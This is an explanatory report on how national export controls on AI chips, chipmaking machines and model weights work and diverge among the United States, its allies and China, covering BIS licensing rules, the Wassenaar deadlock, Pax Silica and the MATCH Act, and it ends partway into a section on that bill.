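# Export controls on AI chips and model weights: how national regimes diverge among allies and rivals

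## How export controls on chips and AI models work

An export control forbids sending a listed item or technology abroad, or to certain users, without a government license. The government can grant the license, with or without conditions, or refuse it. Outside the arms trade, most controls concern dual-use items, which are goods, programs and technologies with both civilian and military uses. AI chips are dual-use because the processors that train a chatbot can also help design weapons. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. In January 2025 it extended its controls, for a time, to AI models.

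Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a study for the US Congress, names three aims that have guided American export controls: to keep a good away from certain foreign buyers, to stop certain sellers from exporting it, and to signal disapproval of a foreign government's actions. A state acting alone can rarely keep a good away from a buyer. The buyer finds another supplier, and the exporter who obeyed loses the sale. The United States and its allies therefore coordinated their controls through a committee called CoCom until 1994, and 42 states now agree on a common list through the Wassenaar Arrangement. The controls on AI chips developed mostly outside that list, and each government has written its own.

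The American system is the most elaborate, and it affects companies in nearly every other country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces its rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

### One shipment through the American system

Suppose an American distributor wants to send Nvidia H200 chips to a cloud company in Shanghai. Whether the distributor needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024).

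The distributor starts by classifying the item. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List on which every entry has a code: 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The main yardstick for these chips is total processing performance (TPP), which combines how fast a chip calculates with how long the numbers are that it works on:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

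Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. Multiplying by the bit length makes number formats comparable, so a chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP in both. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and differs mainly in its memory, so the 1,000 chips bound for Shanghai total about 15.8 million TPP. The rules, as reprinted by the customs regulations website CustomsMobile, require the distributor to calculate that total and enter it on the application. Such totals matter because one US threshold for data centers is 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, and dividing by 15,824 gives 758.

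Whether an export needs a license also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Group D:5 contains those under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS treats Macau the same way in its chip rules. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries for which advanced AI chips needed a license before November 2026, and a new rule that month added five more. Shanghai is in China, so the distributor needs a license on this ground alone.

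The distributor might need a license even if the chips were going to Frankfurt. Exporters need one to supply the chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever that company operates. The requirement dates from November 2023, and BIS confirmed it in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items for Entities* (May 2026) after exporters had begun to ask whether it was still enforced. So the distributor has to find out who owns its customer and whether the customer is on any of the government's lists of restricted parties.

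The end use can also trigger a license requirement. American end-use controls once dealt only with weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 BIS added the production of advanced chips in China, and in November 2026 it added data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Many of these duties depend on what the exporter knows. BIS defines knowledge broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable, and it can infer knowledge when an exporter deliberately avoids finding out, for example by not asking the customer.

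In its application to export H200s, the distributor must report the chip's performance figures and the number of units already sold in the United States, describe how the buyer will screen its own customers, and list remote users from China and seven other places. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before they leave the country. These requirements come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect that January.

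BIS and other agencies judge the application under a review policy that BIS sets in advance. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the application unless the applicant can show a strong reason to approve it. Case-by-case review has no default answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) adopted a presumption of approval for AI chips going to controlled destinations outside Group D:5 and Macau, unless the buyer's headquarters or parent company was in Group D:5 or Macau.

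The review policy can matter as much as the license requirement. Exporting H200 chips to China required a license both before and after January 2026, but that month BIS moved direct exports from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal. A low number of refusals is therefore weak evidence that a policy is lenient.

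Under the January rule, the standard of review also depends on the shipment's route. The distributor's shipment from the United States to Shanghai gets case-by-case review. The same chips would face a presumption of denial if they went to Shanghai from a warehouse in Singapore, or from the United States to the Shanghai company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

### How American rules apply to companies abroad

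The Singapore warehouse illustrates the oldest method, the re-export rule. An American item remains under US export regulations after it leaves the country. Moving it from Singapore to China is a re-export, and selling it to another firm inside Singapore is an in-country transfer. Either can require an American license, even if everyone involved is Singaporean. Foreign products with more than a minimal share of controlled American parts fall under the same regulations. That minimum gives server makers little relief because a covered chip stays under American control after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

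The foreign direct product rule goes further, because it can apply to a product with no American parts. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the product must meet two conditions. It must result directly from certain American technology or software, or come from a plant where an essential piece of equipment results from them. Its destination or user must also be one that the rule covers. The rule has several versions, each with its own list of products, destinations and users.

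An AI chip that a company outside the United States designs and a factory in Taiwan manufactures can still be subject to American regulations. The factory uses American machines, or machines built with American technology, to process and test its wafers. Testing equipment counts as essential under the rule, so one such machine can be enough. If the chip is also powerful enough for entry 3A090, it meets the first half of the test. The second half is now easy to meet because the version for advanced computing applies to destinations worldwide, and BIS kept that scope when it rewrote the chip rules in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) points out. A chip that meets both halves is subject to American regulations but doesn't necessarily need a license. The seller then has to go through the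 same questions about destination, user and use as the distributor did.

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and people whose activities the US government considers contrary to its security or foreign policy. Anyone sending them an item subject to American export regulations needs a license. The telecommunications company Huawei and the memory chip maker YMTC are both on the list. On its own, the list would not stop a foreign supplier from selling them foreign goods, but in August 2020 BIS linked it to the foreign direct product rule by attaching a footnote to certain names. Goods made abroad with specified American technology now come under American regulations if a company with that footnote buys them, handles them or is their final user, or if they go into a component the company has ordered. A Korean supplier may therefore need a US license to sell a Korean product to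 a Chinese customer.

The United States also restricts what its citizens and companies can do, regardless of the product. Since October 2022 they have needed a license to support advanced chip production in China, even when the work involves no American technology. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that allied governments mostly have no equivalent of this or the other American powers.

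### Letters to single companies, and exports that never cross a border

BIS can impose a license requirement without publishing a rule by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which states the items and customers concerned, the review policy and how to apply. Ignoring the letter carries the same administrative and criminal penalties as breaking a published rule. Nvidia and AMD received such letters in late August 2022, more than a month before the general chip rule of October 7, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022).

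Is-informed letters let the government act quickly, but companies selling similar goods may be under different rules without knowing it. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) complained that a company may get a letter when its competitor does not, and that the items in these letters appear on no public control list. Outsiders also have trouble telling how strict American policy is at a given moment, because some of it is set out in private letters.

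Even published rules can arrive with little warning, because the 2018 act exempts BIS from the usual duty to propose a rule and hear comments before imposing it. After the October 2022 rules, companies told BIS that the lack of warning had caused confusion, and that firms unsure of the rules would give up lawful trade to be safe. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment.

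A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the exporting country. If an engineer in California shows a Chinese colleague the controlled manufacturing process for a chip, American law treats this as an export to China. The concept covers sharing technical knowledge and source code, but not handing over a finished chip. It matters most for laboratories and universities, which may need a license before their staff can discuss controlled technology with foreign colleagues.

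### Why model weights are harder to control

Model weights are the learned numbers that make an AI model work. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's answers are good, which can take thousands of chips and many months. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's help or consent.

Chips are far easier to license than model weights. They come from a few factories and have to be physically transported, and a buyer who wants the computing power of 10,000 chips has to obtain 10,000 chips, so smuggling fifty provides only the power of fifty. Someone who obtains a model's weights once can copy the file without limit, and the owner may not notice the loss because the original is still there. The file's size offers little protection, since a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up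 about one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Once a developer has published an open-weight model, anyone may download the file, so there is nothing left to license.

The Bureau of Industry and Security first imposed an export control on model weights in January 2025, covering only the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. It formally removed that control in November 2026.

Remote use raises a related problem, because a customer who rents time on a chip in another country, or sends questions to a model on the developer's servers, receives no chip and no weights. BIS used to advise that supplying computing power in this way was not an export, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026). The new data center rule departs from that advice. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill in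 Congress to give it the power to control remote access. Whether the 2018 act already grants that power is open to dispute.

### Where the supply chain narrows

Export controls work only when buyers cannot easily get the restricted item elsewhere. CSIS cites an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the product reaches its buyer. At a few stages of production, however, nearly all the supply comes from one or two places.

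| Stage | Main location | What the government there can restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | United States | Nvidia and AMD processors, and the software for designing circuits |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | Taiwan | Manufacturing for foreign designers |
| Lithography, which prints circuits on silicon | Netherlands | The extreme ultraviolet machines that only ASML makes |
| Other chipmaking machines and materials | Japan, with the United States | Tools for coating, etching and cleaning wafers |
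| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | The fast memory that sits beside an AI processor |
| Refined minerals | China | Gallium, germanium and rare earths |

The United States can unilaterally stop Nvidia from selling a processor. To keep China from making an equivalent, it also needs the Netherlands and Japan to withhold chipmaking machines, or it has to apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies. The rule is an imperfect substitute for the parts of the supply chain that America lacks, because it depends on foreign firms continuing to need American tools, and each use gives them a reason to look for alternatives. China depends on foreign suppliers for the most advanced machines, but those suppliers and their customers depend on Chinese refineries.

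### Four tests of fragmentation

Export controls are fragmented when governments that could apply the same rules apply different ones. There are four ways to check for this, and they can give different results for the same pair of countries.

1. Do they list the same items? The United States created new entries for AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, outside any international agreement. Japan and the Netherlands added machines to their own lists in 2023. An item that needs a license in one country may leave another freely.

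2. Do they aim at the same targets? American chip controls single out China and name Chinese firms. Japan's list of restricted users covers only those linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, and the European Union has to resort to sanctions law to restrict a particular company. No ally had publicly put Chinese AI and chip firms under controls like the American ones when CSIS made their survey.

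3. Do they follow the same license policy? Two governments can list the same machine and the same destination, and one may approve nearly every application while the other refuses them. This is the hardest difference to see from outside, since licensing decisions are mostly confidential. The policy may also change while the list stays as it is, as happened with the H200.

4. Does one state apply its rules to another's companies? The foreign direct product rule does this to firms in Taiwan, Korea and Europe. China has given itself similar powers: its laws now allow controls on particular countries and on transactions abroad, and rules it issued in October 2024 provide for a counterpart to the Entity List.

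CSIS doubts that gaps in legal powers, which allies could close by passing laws, fully explain the differences under the first two tests. Most of the allies it studied can already control chips and equipment beyond the international lists, and where they have not done so, a lack of willingness and enforcement staff is part of the reason. Differences in reach are harder to fix by passing laws. A manufacturer in a third country can need an American license because of the machines in its factory and a Chinese one because of the minerals in its product, and a license from one government does not bind the other.

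## The stalled Wassenaar list and the national lists that followed

The Wassenaar Arrangement maintains the closest thing to a common international control list for chips and chipmaking machines. Its 42 members include the United States, Russia, India, Japan, South Korea and nearly every EU country. China applied to join in the 2000s, but the application stalled because members worried about China's record on weapons proliferation, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Since 2022, members have failed to agree on controls for several of the technologies most important to advanced computing, and many have added the missing controls to their own laws.

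### How Wassenaar adopts an item, and how one member can stop it

According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, an Experts Group deals with the lists and, like other working bodies, prepares recommendations for the plenary, a meeting of all members normally held each December in Vienna. The plenary decides by consensus, so a single objection keeps an item off the list for about another year. In CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, Allen and Goldston (2025) estimate that adding an item can take up to three years even in favorable circumstances.

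After the plenary adopts new controls, the arrangement publishes the new list and each state then has to put the controls into its own law, as Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains. The controls do not bind exporters until then, so an Italian company that ships a newly listed laser breaks no rule until Italy or the EU has enacted the entry. Even after enactment, each state alone decides whether to allow a particular export. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text of 1996, members notify one another of certain transfers and refusals but keep full discretion over their own.

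The founding text also prohibits directing the arrangement against any state or group of states. American chip controls single out China, so they would not have fitted the Wassenaar list in that form even without a Russian objection.

Russia, a founding member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, has used the consensus rule to veto new entries to the control list since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. SIPRI reports that several major proposals have failed. Russia has an interest in blocking new entries because each one would require export licenses for another technology in countries from which it might buy.

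The deadlock is only partial. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members revised the entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and dropped certain temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. It mentions no new entry for chips or quantum computers. The United States, like Russia, is holding the arrangement back. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back their contacts with foreign governments.

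Members could still discuss the blocked items, and governments used the results in their national controls. In 2024 France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy, Germany and Norway introduced or extended national controls, mostly on quantum computing or semiconductors. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* quotes the Norwegian government's reason for acting together, which is that the controls work only if as many countries as possible introduce the same ones.

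### The American waiver of September 2024

On September 6, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added its own controls and gave other governments a reason to match them. Its *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) created new entries for chip, quantum and 3D-printing items. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Issues New Advanced Tech Controls Including for Quantum Chips* (2024) lists quantum computers and their components, advanced chipmaking machines, equipment for printing metal parts, and the technology for gate-all-around transistors. Chipmakers use these transistors, in which the gate that switches the current on and off surrounds the channel carrying it, in their most advanced processors.

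The new entries have codes ending in 900 to 979, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues Rule on Implementation of Export Controls on Several Advanced Technologies*. AI chips fall under entry 3A090, so they are outside the scheme and remain under their own rules.

The new license requirement applies worldwide, so by default an American company needs a license to sell a quantum computer even to a laboratory in an allied country. But BIS also created a license exception called Implemented Export Controls. The company can ship without applying for a license if the laboratory's government has equivalent national controls on the same item and BIS has listed that country beside the item in a table on its website. Covington's *US Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024) notes that the exception also covers re-exports and transfers.

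BIS can waive the license because the partner country now controls exports of the same items. If a laboratory there later wants to sell the computer abroad, it needs its own government's permission.

The table can change quickly. A new Finnish export control act took effect on September 15, 2024. Two days later, BIS added Finland, Denmark and Japan to certain items in the table, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Updates Eligiblity Table for New Advanced Tech License Exception* (2024) reported. Japan had expanded its own controls on September 8. When CSIS reviewed the scheme later that year, eleven countries qualified: nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia. The table covered 24 technologies, and not every country qualified for all of them. South Korea and Taiwan, two of the most important chip producers, did not qualify for any.

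This required no treaty negotiations, and no member could veto it. A government that matched five American entries could get a waiver for those five while it argued about the sixth. But BIS alone judges whether a foreign control is equivalent, and it can revise the table. The comparison is based on which items a country controls, so a partner might qualify and still approve sales that BIS would refuse.

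The strength of the incentive depends on what a country trades. The waiver saves paperwork and delay on goods that its companies and laboratories buy from the United States. For a country whose manufacturers earn a large share of their income in China, that saving may be small compared with the sales they would lose under a new control. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told Congress that allies would adopt the new, China-specific controls only if they believed their own security required it. He argued in *Kevin Wolf Testimony* that a control meant solely to help American industry would end up hurting it, because no ally would join.

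Countries with matching export controls could receive American goods without a license, while those without them risked having their own exports brought under American law. In December 2024 the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to South Korean chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, citing South Korea's lack of equivalent controls. It left open an exemption if South Korea adopted them.

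### What allied governments can do, and what they have done

A government can accept the American offer only if its law lets it control items that Wassenaar has not listed. The table shows the position Allen and Goldston found in March 2025, updated for the later change to the EU list. It also adds the United Kingdom, which their survey left out.

| Government | Can it control items outside Wassenaar? | Can it restrict named companies? | What it has done |
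|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | In part: it can list items that its members have already committed to control | Only through sanctions, which need unanimity | Added quantum technology, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits to the common list in September 2025 |
| Netherlands | Yes, under Article 9 of the EU regulation | No list of its own | Controlled chipmaking machines from 2023; added quantum and 3D-printing items in October 2024 |
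| United Kingdom | Yes | Outside the survey | Controlled quantum, chip and 3D-printing items in March 2024 |
| Japan | Yes, under its foreign trade act of 1949 | Yes, for links to weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses | Controlled 23 types of chipmaking machine in 2023; added gate-all-around technology in September 2024 |
| South Korea | Since August 2024, if a group of countries coordinates the control | Yes, from a list based on UN sanctions | No chip controls beyond the international lists by March 2025 |
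| Taiwan | Yes | Yes, through its own entity list | Requires licenses for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment going to China |

The European Union has changed most since the survey. Its Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 contains a common list, Annex I, that applies in all member states. The EU long filled this list with items from Wassenaar and the three international groups that deal with nuclear, chemical, biological and missile technology, so a Russian veto at Wassenaar kept an item off the EU list too. Article 9 allows member states to add national controls for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Netherlands, Spain, France, Germany and Italy did so.

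Goods circulate freely inside the EU's single market, so if one member state controls a machine and its neighbor does not, an exporter can move it to the neighbor and ship it from there. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice president of the European Commission, cited this loophole to argue for uniform EU controls.

The Commission had set out possible remedies in a January 2024 White Paper. One was a legal route for adopting controls that Wassenaar members had supported but Russia had vetoed. Another was a forum where governments could coordinate export controls at a political level. The Commission's update to Annex I that September still followed only the international lists. In 2025 it recommended that member states share information before adopting new national controls (Mariani, *Export Controls Beyond Security*).

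The Commission took a larger step on September 8, 2025, when it added quantum technology, chipmaking and testing equipment, and advanced computing circuits to the EU's common list. The additions included technologies whose multilateral control Russia had blocked, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* explains that the EU added these items because member states had undertaken, as Wassenaar members, to control them, even though the arrangement itself had not listed them. The European Parliament had until November 8 to object. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025, counts the EU among those that adopted the blocked controls.

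This narrowed the gap between member states' lists, but national authorities still process the license applications, and Allen and Goldston point out that a government may approve every one it receives. German officials told them that restrictions aimed at a particular country would have to be imposed as sanctions.

CSIS has published conflicting accounts of whether the Netherlands and Japan can control items that Wassenaar has not listed. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a 2026 commentary, describes both governments as unable to do so, but their own 2023 rules contradict this. The Dutch government cited Article 9 when it announced its controls on chipmaking machines, and Japan relied on a provision that allows it to act alone when an export would obstruct international peace and security. Both governments insist that their controls apply to all destinations. Japan's trade minister said in 2023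 that he had no particular country in mind, and a Dutch minister called her country's policy country-neutral.

Until August 2024, South Korea's Foreign Trade Act allowed the government to follow only the lists of the four international groups, so when a member vetoed a control at Wassenaar, Seoul could not adopt it either. That month the legislature added the words "or the equivalent multilateral export control cooperation," which may cover arrangements among a few countries. The government had not used the new power for advanced chips when Allen and Goldston published. They attribute its caution to the economy's dependence on exports and to fear of Chinese retaliation. Customers in China, including foreign companies that assemble products there, took about 60 percent of South Korea's chip exports in 2022.

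South Korea also restricts technology exports outside its export control law. A separate act protects 76 national core technologies, and companies need government approval to export them. The government has used that act several times to stop technology transfers to China, in order to preserve Korean competitiveness.

Taiwan belongs to none of the four international groups, but it copies their lists by way of the EU's. Its rules come closest to the American approach in naming China as a restricted destination for chipmaking equipment. Taiwan also limits chip companies' investments in China and screens travel there by people who work on core technologies. These measures leave a gap for remote work. A research institute funded by Taiwan's government found in 2024 that the Chinese company Bitmain had employed Taiwanese engineers remotely. Bitmain used their expertise and Taiwanese manufacturing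 to design and build controlled AI chips without moving the chips to China.

An ally that has no foreign direct product rule and controls only what crosses its own border lets its companies avoid the controls by moving production abroad. In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea, Japan began to require individual licenses for exports of hydrogen fluoride and other chemicals to that country. Japanese companies responded by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. The goods no longer left Japan, so Japan's rule did not cover them.

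### "Wassenaar minus one"

Some officials and analysts have looked for a way to keep the benefits of a common list without Russia's veto. The United States and the EU discussed this idea, called "Wassenaar minus one," in January 2024. CSIS divides it into three proposals: expel Russia, form a new group, or keep Wassenaar as it is and extend license waivers among countries with similar controls.

Expelling Russia is the least practical option. Wassenaar has no procedure for removing a member, and all 42 members, including Russia, would have to agree to an expulsion. An attempt might also drive out other members that dislike the precedent, leaving what CSIS calls a "minus several" arrangement. Much of the list's value comes from the range of countries that follow it, including members such as India and Turkey and non-members such as Singapore and Israel.

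A new group could choose its members and make decisions faster. CSIS describes suggestions for small groups, modeled on the G7, that would include South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands. But many countries base their national law on the Wassenaar lists, so dissolving the arrangement would leave their controls without that basis. This objection applies only if the new group replaces Wassenaar rather than meeting alongside it. European governments have political objections that are harder to avoid. They fear that a group without Russia would soon target China and that China would retaliate against their trade. They also want assurance that common controls would not mainly benefit American companies.

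European industry has been divided over the remedy. The German engineering association VDMA wanted Wassenaar members to enact the controls they had discussed regardless of Russian vetoes, while two Swedish industry groups preferred a separate EU system. The American Chamber of Commerce in the EU stressed that smaller companies struggle with conflicting national rules.

SIPRI is skeptical of any replacement for the existing groups. It takes the weak support for the proposed alternatives as evidence that the existing groups do something no alternative can, and warns that controls aimed at particular states will make export controls in general look less legitimate. The warning is the more persuasive argument, since the proposals may have attracted little support simply because governments could already get much of what they wanted by copying the blocked entries into national law, as the EU did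 in 2025.

Governments have moved furthest toward the third proposal, license waivers, which experts CSIS consulted regard as the future of export controls. Maintaining the waivers requires staff who can compare foreign rules with American ones item by item and who know which companies supply the technology. CSIS reported in 2026 that many experienced staff had left BIS, including experts who had negotiated earlier agreements with allies.

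Even if all the allies adopted matching control lists, most countries would still not have them. CSIS counts fewer than 40 countries willing to enforce strict export controls and nearly 150 with weak oversight.

### Pax Silica

The United States founded a broader coalition on December 12, 2025, when it signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). The declaration concerns the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centers and models.

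Pax Silica's membership grew quickly. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Germany, the Netherlands and the EU among the members in June. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August, while Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* found 24 on the State Department's list. Taiwan has endorsed the declaration in a joint statement with the United States but has not signed it.

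The signatories promised little on export controls. They recognized the importance of cooperating on "the enforcement of our respective policies to protect sensitive technologies." The word "respective" means each government keeps its own policy. The declaration names no items to control, no destinations to restrict and no standard for judging license applications. It has no voting procedure and nothing to vote on, so it avoids Wassenaar's deadlock. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), describes the declaration as non-binding.

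Ten participants went somewhat further on November 15, 2026, when the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. They agreed to define sensitive technologies, broadly, as those essential to AI supply chains whose theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors would bring a meaningful military advantage or undue economic leverage, or whose misuse could pose significant security risks.

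An exporter could not use this definition to classify a product, because the declaration describes consequences that governments might reasonably disagree about, whereas the American entry for AI chips gives a number that a company can calculate. The ten signatories also resolved to set up working groups, and the five proposed so far cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chain cooperation, supply chain security hubs, and the security of AI systems. Any of the last three might take up export controls, but none is assigned to draw up a common list. Neither the EU nor any of its member states signed, so the Netherlands, home of ASML, is not in the group.

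Restriction may not be Pax Silica's main purpose. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the initiative, said in June that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction." The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes the initiative as less concerned with restricting access to advanced AI than the Biden administration's policies were, and more open to deals. Members might still use their meetings to bring their controls closer together, and governments that would refuse a treaty can join a loose declaration.

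The Dutch case shows how little joining Pax Silica requires. The Netherlands announced its participation in June 2026, while its trade minister was in Washington lobbying against a bill to restrict sales and servicing of ASML's machines in China. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) reported that membership gave the two governments another place to negotiate but did not settle the dispute.

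## Chipmaking machines: the dispute between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan

The bill that the Dutch trade minister was lobbying against in June 2026 concerns lithography machines, which shine light through a patterned mask onto a coated wafer. The chipmaker then etches the pattern into the surface. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometer light and put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, a method called immersion. ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometer light.

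A chipmaker without EUV can still produce advanced chips on immersion machines by splitting one dense pattern into several sparser ones, then exposing and etching the wafer once for each. Every pass has to line up with the one before, and small errors accumulate. The extra passes also wear the machines, which then need maintenance more often, as VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* explains. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, used this method for the 7-nanometer processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone and now uses it for Huawei's AI chips. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* puts the share of usable chips at about 40 percent, against the usual 80, so each good chip costs at least twice as much to make.

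Controlling only EUV machines therefore slows China's production of AI chips but does not stop it. Controlling DUV machines too would restrict it more, but manufacturers also use them to make the ordinary chips in cars and household electronics.

### From one blocked sale to a rule on foreign machines

In 2019 ASML was preparing to ship its first EUV machine to a Chinese customer. The machine contained too little American content for the United States to block the sale under its own rules, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised it with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by amuse on X, American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, and the export license lapsed. ASML has still not delivered an EUV machine to China.

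The American rules of October 2022 went beyond lithography to cover other machines essential for producing advanced chips in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) included a temporary general license for some manufacturing in China of goods for use elsewhere, to limit supply chain disruption. But Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell to China many of the tools that their American competitors now needed a license to sell there.

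Washington spent the following months persuading the Dutch and Japanese governments to close that gap. Japan's decision to restrict key equipment in 2023 was controversial in Tokyo, where some policymakers and executives feared Chinese retaliation and the loss of Chinese customers (Park, 2026, *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*). The Dutch controls of that year covered ASML's most capable DUV machines. In October 2023 the United States added more types of equipment to its own list and required American licenses for two less advanced ASML immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The Dutch government took over the licensing of both models in September 2024, when it extended its own controls to them.

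Chinese chipmakers bought heavily while they could, and their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that China's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to 340 or more.

By December 2024 BIS had found that the Chinese companies it was most concerned about were still buying foreign tools that depended on American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) responded with two new versions of the foreign direct product rule:

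- One covers a list of advanced tools going to any buyer in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
- The other covers a longer list of tools, but only in transactions involving companies that BIS has marked with "Footnote 5" on the Entity List because of their links to advanced chip production.

A single component can bring a foreign machine under either version. The machine meets the product test if it contains a chip from a factory that uses essential American equipment, and BIS presumes that every chip comes from such a factory. A Japanese etching machine with one chip on its control board is therefore presumed to be subject to American regulations, and the exporter has to determine whether they apply before shipping it. For listed tools that contain certain American chips, BIS also removed the usual allowance for small amounts of American content.

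The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then exempted most of the companies that this would have affected. Its *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists 33 countries whose exporters generally do not need the new license. Japan and the Netherlands are on the list, while South Korea and Taiwan are not. Under the countrywide version, exporters in an unlisted country can also qualify if their government adopts equivalent controls. A company with a Chinese parent does not qualify, even if it ships from a listed country.

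The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it exempted the listed countries because their governments belong to multilateral control groups and have the legal authority to control the most important tools. It did not require them to control every tool that the United States did, or to refuse the same license applications. So by the end of 2024, American law could already reach ASML's machines, but BIS had chosen not to use that power against companies in the Netherlands and Japan.

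### Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC in China

The October 2022 rules also affected foreign companies that make chips in China. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea produce memory there, and Taiwan's TSMC has a plant in Nanjing. BIS authorized all three companies to keep equipping their plants for a year. In October 2023 it extended this indefinitely for the two Korean companies by naming their plants "validated end users", which lets exporters ship them approved items without individual licenses. TSMC's Nanjing plant received the same status in 2024.

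BIS reversed course in August 2025. It announced that the Korean companies' plants would lose the status at the end of December, and it told TSMC that its Nanjing plant would too. It said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand capacity or upgrade technology. Shortly before and after the deadline, the United States granted the three companies annual licenses for 2026.

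Chip plant owners order equipment years ahead but now depend on a permission that lasts twelve months. The change also gives Washington a regular chance to pressure these companies and, through them, Seoul and Taipei.

The bill that the Dutch oppose would exempt these plants from its new controls. Both the House and Senate versions exempt a factory that already exists when the bill becomes law, as long as a company based outside China and the other countries of concern still owns and operates it. A new Samsung plant in China would not qualify, nor would an old one sold to a Chinese buyer. The exempt plants would still need the annual licenses required under earlier rules. VietTimes suggests that the Korean companies might even gain from the bill, because it would hold back the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

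### The MATCH Act, step by step

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would let the Netherlands and Japan keep their exemption only if they match American policy. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026. Its main Senate sponsors are the Republican Pete Ricketts and the Democrat Andy Kim. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on April 22 by 36 votes to 8.

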